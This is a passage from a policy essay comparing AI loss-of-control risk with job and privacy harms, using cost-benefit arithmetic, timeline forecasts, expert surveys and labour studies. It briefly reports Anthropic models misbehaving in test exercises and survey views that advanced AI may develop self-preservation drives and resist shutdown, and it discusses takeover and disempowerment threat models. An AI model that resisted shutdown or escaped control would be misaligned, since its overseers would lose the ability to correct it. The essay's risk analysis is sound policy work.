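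There are two further worries about how much improvement is possible. People have usually corrected their failings with other technologies after seeing the damage, but with superintelligence they may get only one attempt. Leading experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun also disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. Swoboda and colleagues ask how much people should trust their ability to find and fix the relevant mistakes when experts disagree this widely.

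Anthropic's incidents are a fair test of the argument because human failings were plainly involved. Someone misconfigured a network, and someone wrote instructions that set no boundaries. If either person had been more careful, the harm might not have happened, as we would expect if the argument is right. But the company had also never tested a model in an exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and that couldn't be solved within bounds. That gap in testing was also a human failing, and Anthropic could identify it only by studying in detail how its models had misbehaved.

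## How severity, probability and preparation time affect what comes first

Harder supervision alone isn't a reason to move any of the forty posts. Governments supervise many things badly, from tax shelters to fishing fleets, and tolerate the results. The reasons AI would be different are in premises 2 to 4, which cover severity, likelihood and preparation time.

### Severity, and what extra effort achieves

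Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity. Much of that severity comes from permanence. Suppose a failure causes 1,000 units of harm a year (an invented number). If people repair the damage after five years, the total is 5,000. If they can't repair it and it lasts a century, the total is 100,000. Losing a career can also be permanent for the worker, but institutions survive and can pay compensation or change the law for later workers. Nobody could do that after a strict loss of control, so premise 2 holds as a claim about what could happen.

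How bad a problem could get doesn't tell a government where its next team would do the most good. Here are two problems, again with invented numbers:

- A certain harm costs 100 units every year. One extra team cuts it by 5%, which saves 5 units a year.
- A catastrophe would cost 100,000 units and has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is 1,000 units a year. To save more than 5 units here, the same team must cut the chance by more than 0.5% of its value, from 1% to below 0.995%.

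The catastrophe has ten times the expected loss, but the team should work on the certain harm if it could cut the catastrophe's chance by only 0.1% of its value, which would save one unit. In general, the team does more good on the catastrophe when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than what it would save elsewhere, where *p* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *r* the proportion by which the team cuts that chance, and *L* the loss. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, the team would need to cut it by more than 5% of its value, and with a chance of 0.01%, by more than half.

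Nobody has a good way of measuring *r*, though people who want more safety work tend to assume that a competent team could easily cut the risk by half a per cent. El Louadi rates the tractability of superintelligence misalignment as "near-zero" and that of labour displacement as high, partly on the ground that people can't design governance for an entity that doesn't exist. If that rating is right, premise 2 could be true and the money would still be better spent on jobs. The rating looks too pessimistic after Anthropic's incidents, where ordinary engineering measures would have helped, but it is unknown how much such measures would help against a superintelligence.

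Neglect is a reason to expect a higher *r*, because the first few people in a field can usually work on the easier problems. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites estimates that about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022, and that spending on reducing catastrophic AI risk was around $50 million in 2020, when companies were spending billions on making AI more capable. The paper calls the underinvestment "colossal". In its model, a benevolent planner who put the risk at only about 1% would still give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. That figure assumes the spending would remove the risk completely, so it is little help in estimating the value of adding one more team.

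A result from information security also limits how much spending a large expected loss can justify. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% (1/*e*) of the expected loss it is protecting against, and often far less, because the last weaknesses cost the most to remove. In the invented example, the limit would be about 370 units a year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the result to AI agents and gives elaborate review of low-stakes actions as an example of misspent money. Applying the limit to a whole society rather than a firm's data breaches is doubtful, because the assumptions about how spending reduces risk may not hold there, but the returns on spending probably still fall.

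### When present lives are enough

The case for preventing catastrophe usually doesn't depend on trillions of people who don't exist yet, though some people reject it because they think it does. The economist Charles Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per head, about $86,000 according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). If that risk is spread over the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that most versions of a fuller model support spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations.

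The amount worth spending depends heavily on how well the spending works. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth spending $10,000 a person, or $500 a year for twenty years, about 0.6% of GDP. Jones also notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This shows that governments will pay such sums, but it is less useful as a guide to spending on AI, because officials in 2020 could count the dead and had some idea of which measures slowed the virus.

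In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar view from within longtermism, which gives great weight to the long-run future. They argue that one prominent longtermist argument goes too far because it implies that people today should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce existential risk. A democratic government can't act on that conclusion. They say ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

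A rough calculation shows when saving people alive today is enough to justify a programme that reduces the risk of extinction. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $10 billion programme has to save 1,000 lives on average to be worth its cost. The United States has about 340 million people, so the programme meets that threshold on American lives alone if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by one in 340,000. A cut of one in a million would save 340 Americans on average, which is too few, but 8,000 people worldwide, which is enough. A cut of one in ten million would save only 800 people worldwide, so only the value of future people could justify the programme. Future people also matter to the case for ranking extinction far above a disaster that kills nearly everyone but leaves survivors who can rebuild.

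### What a longer timeframe adds

People often say that jobs and privacy matter more this year and control matters more over the coming decades. They usually argue that small risks accumulate. If a catastrophe has the same chance *p* every year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A yearly risk of 1% accumulates to about 10% over 10 years and 39% over 50.

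The arithmetic is correct, but harms that are certain accumulate too. Over 50 years, the certain harm in the earlier example adds up to 5,000 units, and the expected loss from the catastrophe to about 39,500. The ratio is roughly eight to one, slightly lower than the ten to one for a single year, because a final catastrophe can happen only once. If the catastrophe also ended the certain harm, the ratio would stay at ten to one. Looking further ahead therefore increases both totals without strengthening the case for putting control first.

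A constant yearly probability *p* is doubtful, and a rising one would change the result. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a severe loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities, which put the chance of the most severe scenarios close to zero for now. That chance could rise steeply as models improve, and it could fall again if people found reliable alignment methods or kept AI away from critical systems.

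Uncertainty about *p* also changes the accumulated risk. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average is 1%, as before, but the accumulated risk over 50 years is about 32% instead of 39%, because each year without the event makes it more likely that the true figure is zero.

None of Bengio's three conditions comes about just because years pass, which affects what a delay would achieve. Five years with no risk followed by two years at 5% add up to about 10%, the same as ten years at 1%. If the risk is a steady 1% a year, holding AI at its present level for a decade would leave that yearly risk unchanged. But if the danger begins when capable systems arrive, slowing their arrival adds safe years in which to prepare. Rules with measurable triggers rest on the same reasoning. If risk grows with capability, officials should watch test results rather than the calendar.

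The same distinction weakens one of El Louadi's arguments. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. El Louadi argues that sixty years without one should make people more sceptical that a catastrophe will happen soon. But for most of those years no machine could do useful AI research, so they are poor evidence about a time when machines can. Even with a constant 1% chance each year, sixty years without an intelligence explosion would be more likely than not.

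### How soon, according to the forecasters

If the danger depends on capability, premise 3 depends partly on when that capability arrives. The most dramatic recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028.

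Lifland and colleagues' biggest piece of evidence was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November. They then extended several recent trends, including staff estimates of how much AI helps them and Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated. Most of the resulting dates fell between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

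The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. A bigger worry is that nearly all of the methods share the assumption that a recent trend at the leading companies will continue. If that trend is a brief spurt, those methods will all be wrong.

The group's record shows how quickly such dates move. It published *AI 2027* in April 2025. At the end of that year, its revised model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the forecast dates moved earlier again. These forecasts cover different milestones, so they don't form a single series, and forecasters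 should change their forecasts when the evidence changes. Still, a ministry that had based its five-year plan on the group's December 2025 dates would have had to replace it within a year.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a discussion with Kokotajlo that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil put the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In this scenario, AI finds much better ways to use a fixed stock of computer chips, and the better AI that results finds still better ways, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Patel's own view lies between the two, and he expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to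 recursive self-improvement*).

The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo matters less for setting priorities than it seems to. A chance of one in five, or even one in ten, over three years is far above the level at which governments usually start to prepare. Both agreed that society needs a workable plan and doesn't have one, although Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. Premise 3 can therefore hold even if the 2027 date is wrong.

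These forecasts cover only the arrival of capable AI, not the chance that it leads to disaster. With invented numbers again, a 20% chance of arrival and a 10% chance that arrival leads to catastrophe give a 2% chance of catastrophe. If both chances are 50%, the result is 25%. Most of the difference comes from the second probability, which extrapolating coding speed can't determine.

### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

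Estimates for that second step vary enormously. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero. To find out why experts disagree, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

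The answers formed two clusters, and people in one see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that operators can always switch them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and they expect drives such as self-preservation to emerge. Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. So people who disagree about the odds of disaster are partly disagreeing about premise 1.

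The disagreement is also partly about what people have read. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is Bostrom's reason for thinking AI might resist being shut down. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin by explaining the concepts. That may help, but the causation could also run the other way, since someone who finds the subject far-fetched has little reason to read about it. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about practical machine learning.

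Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship. The survey also predates the mathematical results of 2026. In it, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, a view that has surely become harder to hold.

Of the experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can think the public debate exaggerates a danger and still want people to work on it. Treating all of the 43% as sceptics would therefore overstate the opposition to safety work.

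### Price's argument and the problem of invented probabilities

Expert estimates range from zero to 99%, so a government could reasonably ask whether it should act on any of them. The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price thinks it should, because the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber-like seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials were scornful, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

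Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would accept a one-off extinction risk below 0.28%, a limit about 28,000 times Price's. Both limits are well under 1%, which many people would call a low estimate of the risk.

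Price adds that the heavier burden of proof falls on people who want to dismiss the risk, even if they are experts, because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe is worse than wrongly investigating one. Criminal courts similarly place the heavier burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

One objection to this reasoning is that it can justify any budget priority, because anyone can invent a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh the money. If you reject the chance as too small, the stranger can make the threat bigger.

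Price replies that a sensible response has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". This answers the case of the mugger, who has no expertise, but is less effective against the complaint that the AI figures are themselves guesses. To that complaint, Price responds that risk managers always work with contested judgements and that doing nothing is also a choice. That is reasonable, but the engineers who worried about Challenger had designed the parts in question, while nobody has built the system that AI experts worry about. Price is also a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which is relevant when weighing the advice to trust people who study existential risk.

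A break-even test is safer than trusting the guesses or throwing them out. In the earlier example, a team that could cut the chance of catastrophe by 5% of its value would do more good working on that risk as long as the yearly chance was above 0.1%. A legislator can decide that the chance is probably above 0.1% without knowing whether it is 1% or 10%. If the case for a programme holds only when the chance is at the very top of the plausible range, or only when *r* is implausibly large, the legislator has good reason to suspect Pascal's mugging.

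Price's principle also works better for measures that would do little harm if they proved unnecessary, because the burden of proof is lopsided only in those cases. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), finds an "overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks, because it would hold up progress with extraordinary benefits. If slowing AI delays cures for diseases, the delay will also lead to deaths. Cass Sunstein, also a legal scholar and a well-known critic of excessive precaution, accepts that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" when a risk may be catastrophic and nobody can determine its probability, but he still wants regulators to choose the least costly way to achieve that margin. Moving four engineers to safety work easily passes such a test, while a worldwide ban on advanced AI would need much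 better evidence about both the danger and the benefits people would give up.

### Safeguards that take years

Suppose a government needs five years to build a safeguard, such as an inspectorate with trained staff, legal powers and reliable tests, and forecasters put the chance that dangerous AI arrives within five years at 5%. If the government starts immediately, the safeguard has a 95% chance of being ready in time. If it waits until the estimate rises to 50%, nearly everyone will be convinced that the danger is serious, but the safeguard will have a 50% chance of being late. The best time to start a slow project is therefore while the danger still looks unlikely, which is also when the project is hardest to fund.

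A higher chance of early arrival also changes which safeguards are worth building. Suppose the five-year safeguard removes 60% of the danger, and a cruder one takes one year to build and removes 40%. Each works only if it is ready before dangerous AI arrives, and arrival is equally likely in each of the five years.

| Chance of arrival within five years | Danger removed by the five-year safeguard | Danger removed by the one-year safeguard |
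|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% × 60% = 57% | 99% × 40% ≈ 40% |
| 50% | 50% × 60% = 30% | 90% × 40% = 36% |

The thorough safeguard is clearly better when arrival looks distant, but the crude one is better when it looks close. A government that takes Lifland and colleagues seriously should therefore ask which parts of its existing safety programme could be useful within a year, and whether slowing AI development would allow time for the rest, as well as speeding the programme up.

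There is less evidence for premise 4 than its frequent repetition suggests. Bengio and colleagues write only that managing potential loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation". At the launch of the International AI Safety Report (2026), Bengio said the gap between the pace of the technology and people's ability to put effective safeguards in place was a critical challenge. Neither statement includes a number of years.

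Preparation time varies widely between safeguards. Isolating a test network takes no new science, but Bengio and colleagues describe alignment as an open scientific problem, and nobody can say whether five years would be enough to solve it. Laws, trained inspectors and international agreements take an intermediate amount of time. Premise 4 holds for these slower safeguards, but a government that treats every safeguard as slow may put off the easy ones.

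Jobs policy also takes time to prepare. A country that wants to retrain displaced workers needs courses and teachers in place before the layoffs. Bengio and colleagues report that studies of retraining have had mixed results, so the country also needs time to find out what works. The stronger reason for putting safety first is that a safeguard against permanent loss of control is useless once control has been lost, whereas a late retraining scheme can still help people.

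### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty of deciding when to act the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm.

A United Nations scientific panel warned more starkly in July 2026 that clear evidence might arrive only after policymakers had lost the chance to use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The OECD post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, which gives the personal views of Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, restated the problem in December. These three findings aren't independent, because Bengio chairs the safety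 report and co-chairs the UN panel, and Tiedrich was a senior adviser on the safety report.

How bad the dilemma is depends on how much policymakers would learn by waiting. They would learn a good deal about effects on jobs. Economists can compare employment in exposed and unexposed occupations each year, and the early results that Bengio and colleagues collected already show no effect on overall employment but declining work for younger people in some exposed jobs. Policymakers may act late, and people will suffer for it, but policymakers will be able to see the problem. For loss of control, the most convincing evidence would be the event itself. Near misses can also provide evidence, although Anthropic took seven months to find one of its own.

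Régis and her co-authors recommend relying less on predictions. Governments can reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads and stay able to change course as they learn more, without agreeing on how likely any particular disaster is. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better off whether the failure comes from criminals, a rogue AI system or a burst pipe. This approach works well for harms that people can recover from, but it offers little protection against a permanent loss of control, for which prevention has to come first.

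The dilemma is also milder for measures that a government can undo. If it hires four testers and the danger turns out not to exist, it has wasted a few years of their salaries and can move them to other security work. Detailed technical rules written into law for today's models may be hard to remove after the models have changed. The case for acting early is strongest for measures that are cheap, reversible and slow to set up. Training people to tell whether an AI system is dangerous fits that description better than most of the laws now under discussion.

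## How job and privacy problems change as AI approaches human ability

The invented comparison between a certain harm and a catastrophe kept the certain harm at 100 units every year, however good AI became. Real job and privacy harms may change as AI improves. If they also grow, evidence that control is getting harder isn't enough to decide where the next post should go, because that depends on which problem is getting worse faster.

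### Employment so far

In the United States, the clearest sign of trouble is among workers in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could automate the work, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two groups most exposed to automation and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

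Firms mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing the ones they had. Employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where people use it more as an assistant. Base pay hardly changed.

It is much less certain whether AI caused this. In a version of the data that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than in the least exposed fifth. The difference fell to 9 points after the researchers accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also accounted for interest rates and remote work, it fell to 8 points, which is too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, but if AI is eliminating graduate jobs, adjusting for the share of graduates removes part of AI's real effect. The researchers'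 own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), adds that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

The best evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark, because it shows which firms and workers used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after chatbots arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, adoption had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out average effects above 2%. Early-career employment was falling in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but firms that had adopted AI did not account for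 the decline.

The Danish evidence seriously weakens the case that AI explains the American figures, but it isn't decisive. The Danish records stop in December 2024, and models have improved enormously since. Comparing firms also misses anything that affects all of them alike. For example, a firm that hasn't bought any AI may still stop hiring trainees because it expects to buy some next year.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined summer 2026, when a new class of American graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly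 in 2026 either. These findings can be consistent with the payroll figures, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a warehouse isn't counted as unemployed. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

Results from other countries also conflict. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that full-time employment of Germans aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell 14%, from about 279,000 in the third quarter of 2022 to 239,000. Germany's ifo Institute, which produced the figures, says that demographic change and longer education could also be factors. Eurofound, an EU agency, studied all 27 member states and found no disproportionate effect on the young. The hiring rate for young people fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, but the rate for people aged 30 to 49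 fell by a slightly larger proportion, from 10.2% to 8.9%.

HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for Canadian workers under 30 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs most vulnerable to replacement. If AI were driving the decline, the rate should have fallen more in the vulnerable jobs.

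Bengio and colleagues cite a study of an online freelancing platform, where writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Freelancers may feel the effect sooner than employees because they have no salary to protect them when demand drops. By contrast, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research by Johnston and Makridis that found higher employment and wage bills, on average, in sectors more exposed to AI, with declines where AI directly replaces people's work.

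AI is therefore probably causing job losses in a few places now, but the losses are probably small overall and are hard to separate from a general slowdown in hiring. The widening American gap is some evidence that these losses are growing.

### From tasks to nearly all paid work

These studies mostly measure the automation of tasks, the mildest of three stages. In the second stage AI replaces whole occupations, and in the third it replaces nearly all paid work. The effects on wages, tax revenue and bargaining power differ so much between stages that trends from one are a poor guide to the next.

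**Automating tasks.** Suppose a city has 100 translators and AI halves the time each page takes. The city needs 75 translators if lower prices lead customers to order 50% more pages, and 125 if they order 150% more. Wages can rise or fall for the same reason. Tax revenue probably holds up, since people are still working and producing more, and translators keep their bargaining power as long as employers can't finish a job without them. Work also changes in ways that pay statistics don't measure. For example, 85% of the Danish chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

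**Replacing occupations.** If AI can do everything a translator does, translators have to compete for other jobs and may lower wages there. They can no longer gain anything by striking, though nurses and electricians still can. The treasury loses some income tax and pays more in benefits, which is a painful but familiar problem. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports that American workers whom the bank classed as probably displaced by AI since 2025 searched for work about a month longer than other laid-off workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later.

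Once AI can replace nearly all paid work, displaced workers have almost no other jobs to move into. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that about 60% of US GDP has gone to workers for more than a century, through every previous wave of automation. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the more complicated ones, but human-level AI could do those as well.

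Wages might rise for years and then collapse, as they do in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues. When AI can do only nine of the ten steps in a job, the person who does the tenth can finish far more work and may earn more. Once a machine can do the tenth step for $2 an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person much more than that. So rising wages in 2027 or 2028 would not rule out a later collapse.

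The tax system would also need rebuilding. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and profits make up the other 40%, and the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. It collects 24% of national income. If labour's share falls to 10%, it collects 16.5% at the same rates. It could close the gap by raising the tax on profits to about 23%. Even at the old rates, it would lose no revenue if the economy grew by half. The shortfall therefore looks manageable, but the government would depend on the owners of AI for most of its revenue, and they could threaten to leave.

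If AI could do their jobs, workers would have little bargaining power. A strike works because the employer loses money while people stay at home, and an employer whose machines do the work wouldn't lose that money.

Even so, human-level AI wouldn't bring about this last stage immediately. Plumbing and nursing need capable robots as well as capable software, and employers need systems that are right every time, which the best models of late 2026 were not. Some people would also pay extra for a human teacher or priest. But the possible harm to workers rises steeply with AI ability, and that rise may follow a long period of reassuring statistics.

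### Collecting data, inferring secrets and watching all the time

Privacy harms don't all respond to better AI in the same way either.

The oldest kind of privacy harm is collecting people's data without their consent. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives two recent cases from European democracies, a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups in Poland. Neither needed human-level AI. Legislators designed consent rules, which require organisations to get permission, and data-minimisation rules, which limit collection to what a stated purpose requires, mainly for this kind of harm. Minimisation is more dependable because people often click "agree" without reading, whereas nobody can steal or misuse data that don't exist. Neither kind of rule does much to stop an agency that is willing to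 hack phones.

Inference is harder to regulate because the sensitive fact may never have been collected. An employee might swap shifts every third Thursday, ask for a parking space nearer the door and stop coming to lunch. None of these facts is medical, but together they suggest chemotherapy. A tactful colleague might work it out and say nothing, but software could look for the same pattern in every employee's records.

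Goldman Sachs made an inference of this sort in its study of layoffs. The government survey it used had no question about whether people had lost their jobs because of AI, so the bank estimated this from each person's occupation and industry, and from whether the employer had abolished the position. This was statistical research and harmed no one, but an insurer or employer could apply the same method to individuals.

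Such guesses can also do harm when they are wrong. Suppose 10 employees in a company of 1,000 have cancer, and the pattern fits 9 of them and 5% of the others. The software will flag about 59 people, of whom about 50 don't have cancer. If managers quietly stop promoting the people on the list, most of those harmed will be healthy and won't know why their careers have stalled.

Consent gives little protection here, because people can't sensibly agree to conclusions that nobody has drawn yet. If enough patients let a company study their habits, it can also recognise the illness in someone who refused. Collecting less data removes some of the clues, but a company still needs some records, such as shift rotas. A rule against using inferred health information in promotion decisions would address the harm more directly, though investigators would need a way to find out what the software had inferred.

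Continuous monitoring depends most on AI ability. Recording everything has long been cheap, but paying people to watch and listen has not. If a million people each spend half an hour a day on the phone, a state that wants to hear every call needs 62,500 listeners working eight-hour shifts. AI that understands speech as well as a person removes the need for those listeners. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an introductory page on AI risk, describes the security expert Bruce Schneier's argument that AI makes it possible to spy on everyone individually. AI could search a city's calls and camera footage to build a profile of any one person, including what they did before anyone suspected them.

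Anthropic's use of AI to search its own records for cases of models misbehaving shows that AI can already read text on a large scale. An employer could use the same kind of system to read every message its staff write.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, can also end up monitoring people without anyone intending it. An agent that manages someone's travel needs access to their email, calendar and payment card, and it works best if it watches all three constantly. Data minimisation, which limits the use of data to what a purpose requires, has less effect when the purpose is as broad as "help me run my life", because almost any data could be necessary. It can still require an agent to delete what it has read and to ask for access one task at a time. The user's consent doesn't cover the friends and doctors whose emails the agent reads.

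Employees can meaningfully consent to monitoring only if they can refuse it. A programmer with three job offers can turn down an employer that wants to record every keystroke, but one whom AI could replace next month probably can't, so workers who lose bargaining power also lose privacy. Kasirzadeh adds that people who think they may be watched censor themselves even when nobody is watching, which would make it harder for those workers to organise.

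### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

All of these harms could grow a great deal without threatening humanity's existence, but Kasirzadeh argues that they could contribute to an existential catastrophe by weakening the institutions that people rely on in a crisis. Under this "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact until a triggering event causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. Under the more familiar "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster.

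The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and plans for a universal basic income have fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to fund them. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and faked video and propaganda have destroyed trust in public information. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, people don't believe official announcements, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

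Job loss and surveillance make it harder for societies to recover from a shock such as a blackout, even if neither caused it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a severe shock, which need not involve AI, hits the world once a decade. If well-functioning societies fail to recover from 1 shock in 1,000, the chance of permanent collapse within a century is about 1%. If distrust and poverty raise the failure rate to 1 in 50, the chance is about 18%.

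Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 demonstrated when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is an awkward example, because most economies were growing again within a year or two. The hypothesis needs a reason why recovery would become impossible, and Kasirzadeh mostly asserts this by describing a scenario in which everything fails together.

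A second objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as realistic and proposes better monitoring and computer simulations. Until someone does that work, the hypothesis describes a plausible mechanism, but we can't tell whether the failure rate is closer to 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000. It still shows that legislators can't simply assume job and privacy harms are serious but survivable.

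### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario that could happen without blackouts or riots and might look like success for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through means such as voting, boycotts and regulation. But much of the reason, they argue, is that these institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have practical reasons to educate people and keep them reasonably content.

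If AI does the work, governments and companies have less reason to serve people's interests. A government funded by taxes on AI companies loses less when its citizens are poor or badly educated. An army of machines won't refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Companies could sell mainly to other companies' AI systems. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks, because each firm or ministry that doesn't replace people loses ground to competitors that do.

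The researchers distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in where the economy or the state is going. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI displaces workers and people can't afford to survive.

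Kulveit and colleagues' closest real example is the "rentier state", a country that gets much of its income from oil or other external sources and so depends less on its citizens. Such states tend to be less responsive to their people and can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. But Norway has plenty of oil and is still a thriving democracy. Its democratic institutions long predate its oil money, which suggests that the order matters. Norway also still needs its citizens to work, so it isn't evidence of what would happen in a country that didn't.

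Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. This suggests that formal political rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while the officials who count the votes and the soldiers who obey the winner are human. The argument depends on whether those rights would last once machines did these jobs too, which no country has tested.

### The reply that societies adapt

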